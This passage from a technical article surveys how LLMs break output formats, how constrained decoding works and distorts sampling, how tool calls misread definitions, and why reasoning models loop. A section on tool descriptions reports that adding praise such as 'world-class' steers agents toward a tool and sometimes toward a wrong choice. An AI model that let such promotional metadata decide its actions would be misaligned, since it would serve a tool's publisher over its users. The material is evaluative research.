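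In practice, the risk of breaking the format varies between tokens, and the risks are not independent. Most tokens in the middle of a word carry almost no risk. Most of the risk comes from a few tokens, such as the first one, the last brace or a quotation mark inside a customer's message. The risk also depends on the type of structure. Two of Ferguson and colleagues' tasks required about 25,000 tokens of JSON per document. The outputs were valid for 39% of research papers, with 16 fields and long lists of citations, but for none of the 42 company financial filings, with 369 fields. A constant risk per token would have given similar rates for both tasks, although part of the difference may arise because a model can shorten a citation list and still produce valid JSON.

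Violations also cluster. Suppose 1% of the shop's orders contain a product name with a quotation mark that always breaks the model's JSON. The average risk per call is still 1%, but the 20 calls in a run all concern the same order, so they all fail or all succeed. Only 1% of runs contain a violation, instead of 18%, and retrying doesn't help those runs. Violations can also cluster because a failed attempt stays in the context, which may be why Granite 4 Small never recovered from its missing brace in Roig's study. The formula shows why long runs need very low error rates, but a tester still has to measure the rate per run.

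### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the format before the server chooses one. As a small example, take a schema that requires an object with one field, `reason`, whose value must be "damaged", "late" or "wrong_item". The server first compiles the schema into a grammar, which lists the allowed tokens for each state of the output. It then repeats four steps:

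1. Find the current state from the output so far.
2. Mask the forbidden tokens by setting their logits to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero.
3. Renormalise, by dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum.
4. Choose a token in the usual way and move to the next state.

The probabilities in the table are invented, and each word or symbol counts as one token.

| Output so far | Allowed next | Before masking | After masking |
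|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `{` | `{` 98%, `Sure` 2% | `{` 100% |
| `{` | `"reason"` | `"reason"` 90%, `"order_id"` 10% | `"reason"` 100% |
| `{"reason"` | `:` | `:` 100% | `:` 100% |
| `{"reason":` | The three reasons | `"damaged"` 60%, `"broken"` 25%, `"wrong_item"` 10%, `"late"` 5% | `"damaged"` 80%, `"wrong_item"` 13%, `"late"` 7% |
| `{"reason":"damaged"` | `}` | `}` 97%, `,` 3% | `}` 100% |

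In the fourth row, the mask removes "broken", which is a sensible word but not a permitted reason. The other three options add up to 75%, so "damaged" rises from 60% to 60/75, or 80%. After the closing brace, the grammar allows only the end of the output.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested two constrained-decoding programs, Outlines and XGrammar, on five small open models. Without them, 79 to 100% of outputs fitted the schema, depending on the model. With either program, all outputs did. XGrammar slowed generation by less than 4% on most models. Outlines slowed it by 9 to 13% and also took several seconds to compile each schema before generation began.

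### How masking distorts the output

Masking checks whether a token is allowed now, but not how likely the model is to finish with a valid output after that token. It can therefore force the model into continuations that the model assigned low probability.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a grammar for strings of five binary digits. If a string starts with 1, the other four digits can be anything, which gives 16 valid strings. If it starts with 0, the rest must also be zeros, so only 00000 is valid. Suppose the model without constraints is equally likely to produce any of the 32 possible strings. If the server let the model write freely and threw away invalid strings, 17 equally likely strings would remain, and 00000 would have a probability of 1/17, or about 6%. With masking, the first digit is still 0 half the time, because the grammar allows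 both digits, and the mask then forces the other four to be zeros. The output is therefore 00000 half the time, 8.5 times as often as it should be.

To avoid the distortion, the server would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model would complete a valid output after choosing it. This gives 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 for a first digit of 0 and 1/2 × 1 = 16/32 for a 1. Renormalising these gives the correct probabilities, 1/17 and 16/17. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states the same requirement for grammars in general. The chance of a valid completion is usually impractical to compute, because it depends on all possible continuations.

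The refund agent could have the same problem. Suppose a customer reports a lateral crack in a mug, and the model gives "damaged" a probability of 45% and "late", the first token of "lateral crack", 55%. Without the mask, the model would follow "late" with "ral" 99% of the time. The mask allows "late" because it is a permitted reason, but then blocks "ral", so the agent reports a late delivery in 55% of calls. If the server instead generated without the mask and discarded invalid outputs, "late" would make up only about 1% of the remaining outputs (0.55% / (0.55% + 45%)).

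Methods that correct the distortion by repeated sampling can take up to 20 times as long as plain masking. Özgü and colleagues instead trained a small additional model to estimate each token's chance of leading to a valid output, using information the parser already has. The average error (KL divergence from the correct distribution) was 4 to 5 times lower than with masking, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long.

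### What constrained decoding cannot prevent

Even perfect masking guarantees only that a finished output will have the required form. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that masking doesn't guarantee that the output will end or that its content will be correct. If the model reaches the length limit before it writes the closing brace, the JSON is still invalid. Constraints may make this more likely, because the model cannot skip required fields when it is running out of space.

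Providers also support only part of the JSON Schema standard. When Ferguson and colleagues repeated their 210 attempts with the providers' own structured-output modes, the share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%. Most of that drop, 26 of a net 30 outputs, came from the résumé schema, which all three providers rejected. A rejection like this happens every time, so the developer will find it on the first test.

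A schema cannot express some rules. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes a logical argument as numbered steps. A schema can require each step to have a number, but it cannot require the numbers to be unique or each step to rely only on earlier ones. The system therefore checks these two rules after parsing, even when the provider enforces the schema.

### Measured violation rates

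Good models rarely break the format on small tasks. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 models 5,000 questions about short texts, with a JSON schema in each prompt but no enforcement. For the median model, 97.5% of outputs fitted the schema. The figure was 99.97% for GPT-5.4 and 85.8% for the small open model GPT-OSS 20B. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports compliance rates of 99.0 to 100% for four models on 2,417 questions, with valid JSON enforced where the software supported it.

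Rates are lower for weaker models and harder tasks. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic problems. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) used simple puzzles to test three models small enough to run on a phone or laptop.

| Study | Test | Valid without enforcement | Valid with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 3 models, 115 questions on meeting transcripts | 77–87% | 81–96% |
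| Ferguson and colleagues | 6 models, 35 PDF documents | 51% | 37% |
| Lee and colleagues | 6 open models, JSON answers to reasoning problems | 65% | 96% |
| Chavan | 5 small models, 14 tasks | 79–100% | 100% |
| Ray | 3 very small models, 1,000 puzzles | 62% | 100% |

Enforcing the format helped most where the model often broke it otherwise. In the meeting test, two Gemini models improved by almost 10 percentage points, but GPT-5.4 fell from 87% to 81%. That drop is only seven questions, and some of the answers may have hit the 2,048-token limit. Providers have released newer models since these tests, so current rates are probably better.

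We can't tell from these percentages whether the violations are intermittent. Singh and colleagues evaluated the models at temperature zero and reported the share of questions with valid output. Like Maverick's success rate on Q502, that share is an average over different inputs. Chavan checked for intermittency by running small models at three temperatures with three samples each, and found that the failures were stable. One typical mistake was writing a price as the string "4.98" instead of the number 4.98. Most of these violations were therefore closer to Bohrbugs than to Heisenbugs, although so few samples would usually miss a failure that occurs 1 or 2% of the time.

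Testers can't always repeat such a check. Five of the nine models in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) do not let the user set a temperature.

### Whether format requirements lower the quality of answers

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) found that format requirements, especially enforced JSON, could make models worse at reasoning but better at classification. Parsing errors were not the main cause. Later researchers tried to solve the problem by correcting the distortion caused by masking, which blocks tokens that would break the format.

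Lee and colleagues tested whether masking caused the drop in accuracy, scoring answers even when the format was wrong. On average, the six open models answered 61.5% of the problems correctly in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when constrained decoding was added to that prompt. The format request thus lowered accuracy by about four percentage points, and masking lowered it by less than two more. Most of the structured answers were shorter than the free-text ones, and correct answers most often became wrong when the length changed a lot.

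Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a format. But when Lee and colleagues also enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points. The model often filled the answer field with a placeholder instead of doing the calculation.

The best-supported remedy is to let the model reason before it writes the structured part. Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer to the required format was significantly more accurate than the one-step version in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly less accurate in two. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) likewise found that structure does harm mainly when the model has to produce it while reasoning. A single call can also leave room for reasoning, as in *Prove What You Can*, where the schema puts a free-text field before each structured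 decision. Accuracy was about the same as with free reasoning, or up to 1.4 points higher.

Some experiments found much larger losses from enforcement. In Ray's puzzles, a schema with room only for the final answer reduced accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to tool calls, but Ray also ran a test closer to an agent's work, in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters had to schedule 200 meetings. Its calls were always valid, but enforcing the schema reduced the share of correct ones from 91.5% to 48%, almost always because the duration was wrong. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), constraints helped weaker models, but the first-attempt accuracy of the large model Hermes 4 405B fell from 92.5% to 35%.

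In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) gave school mathematics problems to Qwen 2.5 7B. The model produced correct answers in valid JSON 74% of the time with written format instructions, but only 33% of the time with enforcement. The prompt may explain part of this difference, because the enforced version had no format instructions. Lee and colleagues had excluded that combination because it led to incoherent output. A developer who turns on enforcement should therefore still describe the format in the prompt, and check that the answers are correct as well as valid.

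### A violation that lasted for 113 reports

*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Hyukjoo Lee, 2026) describes a system that wrote and repaired tests for a large web application. A Planner agent described a test, a Coder agent wrote the program for it, and the harness extracted the program from the Coder's reply. The system produced 300 reports over 126 days. In 113 of them (38%), the harness found no code to extract, even though the Planner had described a plausible test.

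All 113 failed reports came in one unbroken sequence, so the failure was probably not intermittent, despite the overall rate of 38%. If each report had failed independently with a probability of 38%, the chance that 113 given reports would all fail would be about 10⁻⁴⁸, so some condition must have changed. Hyukjoo Lee suspects that information accumulated in the system and disrupted the Coder's output. A model update or an altered prompt could have caused the same pattern, and the study contains only summary data, which isn't enough to identify the cause. The Coder may even have written good programs in a form that the harness did not recognise.

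Whatever the cause, the failure was systematic while it lasted. The working definition's *p* was close to 1 under the new conditions and close to 0 under the old ones, so the average of 38% describes neither period. The system retried up to 16 times without success. Hyukjoo Lee recommends checking for extractable code each time the Coder hands over its output, so that the system can stop when there is no program to repair.

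### Lenient parsers and repair prompts

A lenient parser accepts some outputs that a strict parser rejects, for example by removing a code fence, deleting a trailing comma or finding the JSON inside a sentence. The choice of parser can greatly change the measured failure rate. When Galeone and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for answers in JSON, it put every answer in a code fence. A strict parser accepted none of them, but with a more lenient parser, 95.7% of the answers were correct. A tester therefore has to record the parser as part of the conditions *C*.

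A repair prompt sends the invalid output back to the model with the parser's error message and asks for a corrected version. In *Prove What You Can*, 34 of 4,085 responses needed a repair prompt, and two of those were still invalid afterwards. The first-attempt violation rate was 0.8%, but a developer who logged only final results would see 0.05%. If a model update doubled the first-attempt rate, the final rate might hardly change, and the developer would notice at most slower responses and higher costs.

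*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* reports first attempts separately for this reason. Every retry in that study included the error message, so the results don't show whether a second attempt would have succeeded without it. If a harness saves every raw output, parsing error and repair, a tester can calculate both rates later.

Lenient parsing can also make a failure worse. Suppose the refund agent's output breaks off after `"amount": 12`, before the last two digits of 1200. A parser that adds the missing brace produces a valid object, and the customer receives 12 cents instead of 1200. *templar* avoids this error with a more cautious parser, which keeps only complete structures, never adds a value, and still checks the result against the schema. The parser recovered 12 calls. Under the same rules, the refund agent's harness would discard the unfinished amount, find a required field missing,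 and reject the call.

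## Tool calls that misread the tool's definition

A validator can reject a tool call before it runs if the call breaks the declared schema. But the tool will usually carry out a call that satisfies the schema, even if the call means something other than what the tool's designer intended.

The table shows both kinds of mismatch for the refund agent. The last row assumes that the shop has added a second tool, `issue_store_credit`.

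| Call for the broken mug in order 4417 | Mismatch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `reason` is missing | Declared | The validator rejects the call |
| `"amount": "1200"`, a string instead of an integer | Declared | The validator rejects the call |
| An invented argument, `"currency": "USD"` | Declared, if the schema forbids extra arguments | The validator rejects the call |
| `"amount": 12` | Intended | The customer receives 12 cents |
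| The customer number in place of the order number | Intended | The payment system finds no such order, or refunds someone else's |
| `issue_store_credit` instead of `issue_refund` | Intended | The customer receives a voucher |

### Calls that a validator can catch

In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), declared mismatches include missing arguments, wrong types and calls to tools that don't exist. Many of the violation rates in the previous section include these mismatches.

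In *MCPGen* (2026), models wrote programs that combined several tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Of 743 failed executions with usable traces, 237 (31.9%) failed because an argument violated a tool's schema. Validation stopped these calls before the tool ran. Automatic rules assigned the causes, so the share is approximate. Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini often passed arguments of the wrong type, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet failed more often because of syntax and import errors in their programs.

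A model may also invent a tool. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) includes a trace of a telephone-support agent whose model weights were stored at 4-bit precision, a common way to save memory. The agent called two tools that it didn't have, ten times in total, even though every call returned a "not found" error. In a successful run of the task, the agent delegated this kind of check instead of calling an invented tool to do it.

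### Valid calls with the wrong meaning

Constrained decoding can prevent most declared mismatches, but it doesn't help with undeclared ones. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested it on BFCL, a benchmark that compares each tool call with the expected function and arguments. The Llama and Mistral models it tested already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcing the schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points.

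One reason is that data types carry little meaning. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two string arguments, one a database query and the other a web address. An order number and a customer number can both be strings too. The tool may not detect a mix-up. Ananto and colleagues tested 3,405 MCP tools for security bugs and found verified bugs in 343, many of which accepted input that their documentation ruled out.

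Models often make mistakes with units. In a trace from *ReflectPO* (2026), a user asked an agent to set a budget limit of 20,000 yuan, which the agent had to enter in dollars. It first set the wrong limit and later corrected it to $2,857.14. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), researchers altered partial solutions to mathematics problems, in one case replacing 180 minutes with the equivalent 10,800 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed the change of unit and answered correctly, but GPT-4o mini continued in seconds and answered 9,600 seconds. Models often checked their work when they met an arithmetic error, but they often failed to notice a unit error.

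A prompt may mention the unit only once, so a small edit can remove it. *Janus* (2026) describes a loan system in which one model extracts the requested amount in euro cents and another decides whether to recommend approval. The second model's prompt gave the lending limit as 5,000 euros, followed by the same amount in cents. One version of the prompt omitted that sentence, which was the only one that mentioned cents. Another version restored the unit but not the limit.

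Some wrong outcomes involve no misreading. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with a travel budget of 1,500 euros that books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a non-refundable flight. The paper explicitly excludes calls with the wrong meaning, such as booking the wrong city.

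The refund agent could have a similar problem if the payment system made the refund but the confirmation got lost. A harness that retried the call would pay the customer twice, even though the model had correctly requested one refund. An MCP tool's definition can include whether a call is safe to repeat, but Trofimov and Novikov found that many don't. Of the 98,291 tools they surveyed, 26% had none of the four standard annotations. Excluding one publisher, which supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every field, the share was 47%.

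### How a definition's wording affects the model

The model receives a tool's definition as text in its context, along with the customer's message, but cannot inspect the tool's code. This text influences the probability of every token the model writes, so the names, descriptions and order of the tools can all change which tool it calls and what arguments it passes.

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, gave five models released in 2026 a request and a choice of tools that differed in one respect, and varied the order of the tools. When two email tools differed only in the name of the recipient field, the models chose the tool with `recipient_id` over the one with `to` in 1 to 10% of trials, and the tool with `receiver` over the one with `to` in 35 to 51%. A likely explanation is that `recipient_id` suggests an internal identifier rather than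 an email address. Adding the same field descriptions to both tools removed the bias against `recipient_id`.

Both tools could send the email, so neither choice was an error. But the same name did cause errors in another test, where the user wanted to copy in a second person and only one tool had a field for this. All five models chose that tool in every valid trial when its recipient field was named `to`. After Li and colleagues renamed the field to `recipient_id`, three of the models chose the tool in only 53 to 67% of trials. In the rest, they chose a tool that couldn't copy in the second person.

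Models chose a tool more often in 21 of 30 comparisons when its description explained parameters or return values, and never clearly less often. These descriptions were also longer than the alternatives, so the increase could have come from the explanation, the length, or both.

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, added neutral filler to tool descriptions to keep their lengths similar. Adding four kinds of praise, such as "world-class", still raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points in two small OpenAI models. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports that some edits to descriptions increased a tool's use tenfold.

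Praise in a tool's description led to wrong choices only when the tool's limitation was a number. In one of Wang's tests, the agent had to handle a 300 MB file, and the tools had limits of 5 MB and 2 GB. GPT-5.4 nano chose the 5 MB tool in 50% of trials without praise and in 80% with it. It never chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. Wang notes that the hardest cases required converting units or noticing a small shortfall, but the test had too few applications to establish the cause.

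Listing the limits as separate fields and removing the praise raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%. Nano already chose correctly 84% of the time with ordinary prose and no praise, so the fields helped mainly by reducing the effect of the praise.

### Tool order, long lists and the decision to call

When tools have identical listings, a model can distinguish them only by their order. In Wang's study, the first tool's share of choices was about 72 percentage points higher than the second's. Li and colleagues found that when two tools for placing orders differed only in their names, all five models chose the first one in 92 to 100% of trials. But the preference can reverse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always chose the first tool in that test, but in one of Wang's experiments it chose the first in only 21% of trials.

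The order of tools in the list matters much less when one tool is clearly right. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reordered a list of 15 tools and found that instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters stayed close to 100% accuracy wherever the correct tool appeared. For equivalent tools, *BiasBusters* (2025) found that raising the temperature only slightly reduced a model's preference for one over another.

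When the catalogue of tools is very large, the harness may give the model only a shortlist. In one test in *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), only 19.4% of the shortlists produced by a simple keyword search included all the required tools, compared with 77.8% for a method that first chose the right service. If a required tool is missing from the shortlist, a model that picks the wrong tool may still have read every definition correctly. The trace therefore needs to include the shortlist that the model received.

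The wording of a request also affects whether the model calls a tool. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, gave open models the same questions in five wordings, using greedy decoding. On questions about graphs, Llama 3.1 8B called a tool in nearly every run with one wording and in fewer than a third with another. The main cause was an instruction about the form of the answer. Without it, the difference between the highest and lowest tool-call rates fell from 69 to 9 percentage points.

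Other models reacted to different wordings, so no single phrasing was bad for all of them. On questions about molecules, two changes solved most of the problem. With a different description of the tools, three models called a tool in 94 to 100% of runs, though a third description helped much less. Using each model's own tool-calling format instead of plain text raised the rate to 100% for the three models tested. On questions about tables and mathematics, some models still varied widely in how often they called a tool, even when using their own formats.

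### A study of 1,140 repeated runs

Most of these experiments compare different definitions or requests, but Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, repeated identical tasks to see how much an agent's tool calls varied. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1, which gave 1,140 traces. The tasks included finding contacts, scheduling meetings, calculating the value of stock, and answering vague requests such as "What should I focus on this week?" The ten simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so the variation came from the models and their servers.

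Yagubyan compares the traces with two measures. Tool-sequence similarity considers only the names of the tools and their order. For two runs with tool sequences *s* and *t*, it is

1 − *d*(*s*, *t*) / max(|*s*|, |*t*|),

where *d* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other, and |*s*| is the number of calls in *s*. The score for a task is the average over all pairs of runs.

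Argument consistency compares the arguments at each step that both runs reach. If *A* and *B* are the two sets of argument names and values, the score for the step is

|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

or the number of identical arguments divided by the number of distinct ones. If the two runs call different tools at a step, the step scores zero. The result is the average over all compared steps.

Suppose the refund agent also has a tool `get_order`, which looks up an order by its number. Here are three possible runs:

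- **Run 1:** `get_order` for order 4417, then `issue_refund` with 4417, 1200 and "damaged".
- **Run 2:** The same calls, but with an amount of 12.
- **Run 3:** Only `issue_refund`, with 4417, 1200 and "damaged".

Runs 1 and 2 use the same tools in the same order, so their sequence similarity is 1. Their first calls are identical, so the argument score is 1. Their second calls share the order number and the reason but have different amounts, so two of four distinct arguments match, for a score of 0.5. The average argument score is 0.75.

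Runs 1 and 3 differ by one deletion, and the longer run has two calls, so their sequence similarity is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. They call different tools at the first step, which gives an argument score of 0, and the shorter run has no second step to compare. Yet both runs pay the right refund, while the pair with the higher scores includes a refund of 12 cents.

Across the real traces, sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69. GPT-4.1 mini had the highest scores, 0.92 and 0.81. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest sequence similarity, at 0.71, and used 3.3 different tool sequences per task on average. The final replies matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons.

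Tool calls were less consistent on vague tasks than on clear ones, with an argument consistency of 0.52 compared with 0.72 and a sequence similarity of 0.79 compared with 0.89. Yagubyan concludes that developers gain more from clarifying a task than from changing the model. The evidence for this is weak, because argument consistency varied slightly more between models, from 0.57 to 0.81, than between vague and clear tasks.

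Of the pairs of runs that diverged, 60% did so within the first two steps. Yagubyan therefore suggests checking the first two calls of each run against a reference. But even the hard tasks took only three calls on average, so many runs had few later steps in which to diverge. The 60% figure may not apply to agents that make dozens of calls.

Yagubyan also scored each trace as correct or incorrect, and 77.1% were correct. The share was 90.2% where sequence similarity was high and 61.2% where it was low. The paper's text describes these groups as the upper and lower halves, but a chart shows the same figures for the top and bottom thirds. Part of the difference comes from the scoring method, because a correct trace had to contain all the required tools. A run that skips one is scored as incorrect and also lowers the sequence similarity.

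The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be more consistent. Each category had only three or four tasks. Yagubyan also excluded Claude Haiku 3.5 because more than 15% of its tool calls were malformed, so the averages are weak evidence about the least reliable models.

### Whether variation in arguments is harmless

Argument consistency was not significantly correlated with whether a run was correct (correlation 0.12), and Yagubyan calls this kind of variation benign. That is plausible for many of the tasks, since a contact search that ignores capital letters returns the same person for "Alice" and "alice", and an email can express the same message in many ways. But none of the ten tools paid out money, so the study did not test variation in payment amounts.

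The conclusion doesn't apply to every argument, as the refund agent shows. Suppose the agent looks up the order and issues the refund in all ten runs, but writes 12 instead of 1200 in one of them. Of the 45 pairs of runs, the nine that include the faulty run score 0.75 and the other 36 score 1, so argument consistency is 0.95. Sequence similarity is 1. The agent looks very reliable on both measures, even though one customer in ten receives 12 cents instead of 1200.

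Suppose the refund tool has a fourth argument, a free-text note, and a second agent always refunds the right amount but words the note differently every time. In each pair of runs, the refund calls share three of five distinct arguments, which gives 0.6. Averaging this with the score of 1 for the identical lookups gives an argument consistency of 0.8, so this harmless agent scores lower than the one that underpays customers.

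The measure gives every argument the same weight and treats every difference as equally large, so a tester who wants to detect the wrong refund needs to check the amount itself. There is some evidence that wrong argument values are common. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cite an earlier study in which models' calls matched the expected ones less often when requests were reworded, and much of the drop came from the argument values.

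### Bad luck or an ambiguous definition

The refund tool's definition specifies that the amount is in cents. In an invented example, the model might then give 1200 a probability of 99.9% and 12 a probability of 0.1%, so a refund of 12 cents would be an unlucky draw that happens about once in a thousand runs. If a developer deleted the words "in cents", the probabilities might change to 60% and 40%, because the order record lists the mugs at $12. Whether a given run failed would still be random, but the ambiguous definition would cause the high failure rate.

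A check on the amount or a lower temperature may be enough to handle the rare slip. With the ambiguous definition, a lower temperature might only make the model misread it every time. Restoring the two missing words would be much more effective.

A high failure rate on a simple call suggests that the definition is ambiguous, but consistent behaviour doesn't prove that it is clear. The models that nearly always chose the first of two equivalent tools had no reason to prefer it. Their preference would look like a firm decision if the test kept the tools in a fixed order, and like random variation if the harness changed the order on each run. Repeating the runs with a clearer definition is the most direct way to tell ambiguity from chance.

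Sometimes the model needs information that the tool's definition doesn't contain. In another of Roig's tasks, Llama 4 Maverick sometimes guessed wrongly how a data file named its regions, though it could have read the file to find out.

### The same weights from different providers

Anyone can serve an open-weight model, and the results can differ greatly between providers. When Moonshot AI ran its model Kimi K2 on a set of 4,000 requests, the model made 1,286 valid tool calls and none that broke a schema. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran the same set on vLLM, an open-source serving program, and at first got only 218 valid calls.

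The engineer found three causes, none of them in the model's weights:

1. The software that assembled the prompt left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool.
2. The software converted empty messages in the conversation history into a list. The prompt template then printed the list's programming notation into the prompt.
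3. Some old tool calls in the history had identifiers in an unusual format, which the model imitated. The parser could not read them and discarded otherwise valid calls.

After fixes to the first two problems, the model attempted 1,325 calls, and about 1,000 (76%) were valid. Many of the invalid calls were to tools missing from the current request, such as an image generator that had appeared earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's own service prevents this with constrained decoding, which vLLM did not yet offer for Kimi's tool calls.

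Moonshot AI publishes a test that lets users check other providers. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, it explains that wrong sampling settings caused many of the poor results users reported, and that it also found widespread differences between its own service and others. Moonshot sells access to its models, so it has an interest in such comparisons, but the vLLM engineer's results support the general point.

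EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the test replays a fixed set of prompts and compares the provider's behaviour with that of Moonshot's service. One score measures whether both call tools on the same prompts. It combines precision, the share of the provider's calls that match one of Moonshot's, with recall, the share of Moonshot's calls that the provider reproduces. After the fixes, vLLM had a precision of 82% and a recall of 85%. The other score is the share of calls that satisfy the schema. Neither score checks whether the arguments have the intended meaning, so a mistaken refund of 12 cents would pass.

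Providers also differ in how they serve open models other than Kimi K2. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) counted 23 providers for DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025 and found that services offering the same open models differed in their context limits, supported features and error messages. It did not measure the accuracy of tool calls. If a routing service sends a developer's requests to several providers, a fault that always occurs at one of them will look intermittent.

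The harness can also corrupt a call. Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*, classified 5,669 bug reports about five popular agent frameworks. About a quarter of the bugs had API-related causes, and 76% of all the bugs led to incorrect behaviour. To tell whether the model or the harness is at fault, a developer needs the exact text the model received and its raw output. When the vLLM engineer assembled the prompt separately and sent it to a simpler interface, most of the failures disappeared, which led the engineer to the missing marker.

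## Generated text that repeats without end

In a text loop, a model repeats the same words or the same line of reasoning within one output. For example, Llama 4 Maverick produced a thousand fragments of "Returns:" in Roig's study.

### What counts as a loop

Ordinary text also contains repetition, so a tester needs a rule for deciding when an output is looping. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, count an output as looping if it contains the same sequence of 30 tokens at least 20 times. If the refund agent keeps writing the same ten-token apology, three apologies in a row make a 30-token sequence. By the 22nd apology, that sequence has appeared 20 times, counting overlaps.

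Changing the rule's 30 tokens to 20 or 40 changed no model's rate by more than 4 percentage points. But a much looser rule of ten tokens and ten appearances raised the rate for one model, QwQ-32B, from 4% to 49%. Pipis and colleagues read outputs that only the looser rule had flagged and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as a long mathematical expression that the model had to write many times.

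*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) classified 56.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers to problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics contest as loops, but a single repeated step heading can satisfy its rule for what counts as a loop. The answers classified as loops were correct more often than the others (25.9% compared with 16.1%), so much of the repetition was probably harmless. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used a different rule and different settings, and found loops in only 3.3% of the same model's answers.

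A rule that looks for exact repetition can also miss obvious loops. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists. In one list of the 88 constellations, the first 47 entries were mostly correct and the other 41 were all "Volans". Each entry had a new number, so no long sequence of tokens recurred. Their detector therefore looks for four identical lines in a row after removing the numbers, as well as for exact repetition at the end of the output. On 81 outputs that people also judged, 88% of the loops it reported were real, and it found 82% of the real loops.

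### From GPT-2 to reasoning models

The problem is older than chatbots. In 2020 Ari Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to what they called neural text degeneration, in which models such as GPT-2 produced dull, repetitive text when the software always favoured the most likely continuation. Later researchers linked this to repetition in the training data. The problem became less severe as models grew and the data improved.

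Looping returned with reasoning models. Their training texts often restate the problem, check a result or go back to try another approach, and each of these steps revisits earlier text. Pipis and colleagues found that reasoning models in the Qwen and Phi-4 families looped a lot, although the ordinary chat models they were built from hardly did.

### Looping on competition problems

Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models the 60 problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. Each model answered each problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with up to about 30,000 tokens per answer and no repetition penalty. Every model repeated text in loops at low temperatures, and did so less as the temperature rose.

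At temperature zero, small models looped more than large ones from the same family. Of the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model, the one with 1.5 billion parameters looped 76% of the time and the one with 32 billion looped 37% of the time. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on the output of QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. Hard problems also caused more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest.

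The best clue to the cause is that students loop more often than their teachers. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more often. Pipis and colleagues conclude that loops come largely from errors in what the student learned.

The Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception, because they looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, presented it, and then repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." They presented an answer less often on hard problems.

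### Why a model goes back instead of forward

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways in which learning errors cause loops. In one, the next useful step is hard to learn, but an easy step back, such as restating the problem, is always available. In their Proposition 3.1, *n* equally common situations each have their own correct step forward. In the training data, the correct step follows with probability 1 − *p* and the easy step back with probability *p*. A model that cannot tell the situations apart learns to give the easy step a probability of *p* and each of the *n* forward steps only (1 − *p*)/*n*.

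With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 5, the easy step back keeps a probability of 0.30, while each forward step gets 0.7/5 = 0.14. A teacher that recognises the situation would go forward with probability 0.7. The student's most likely step is back, so greedy decoding goes back, returns to the same choice and goes back again. At the same *p*, three indistinguishable forward steps are enough to cause this loop.

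The proof is short. Training minimises the average loss

−*p* ln *q*₀ − ((1 − *p*)/*n*)(ln *q*₁ + … + ln *q*ₙ),

where *q*₀ is the model's probability for the easy step, *q*₁ to *q*ₙ are those for the forward steps, and all of them add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one step to another must not reduce the loss, which requires *p*/*q*₀ = (1 − *p*)/(*nq*ᵢ) for every forward step *i*. The probabilities are therefore proportional to the weights *p* and (1 − *p*)/*n*. These weights already add up to 1, so the probabilities equal them.

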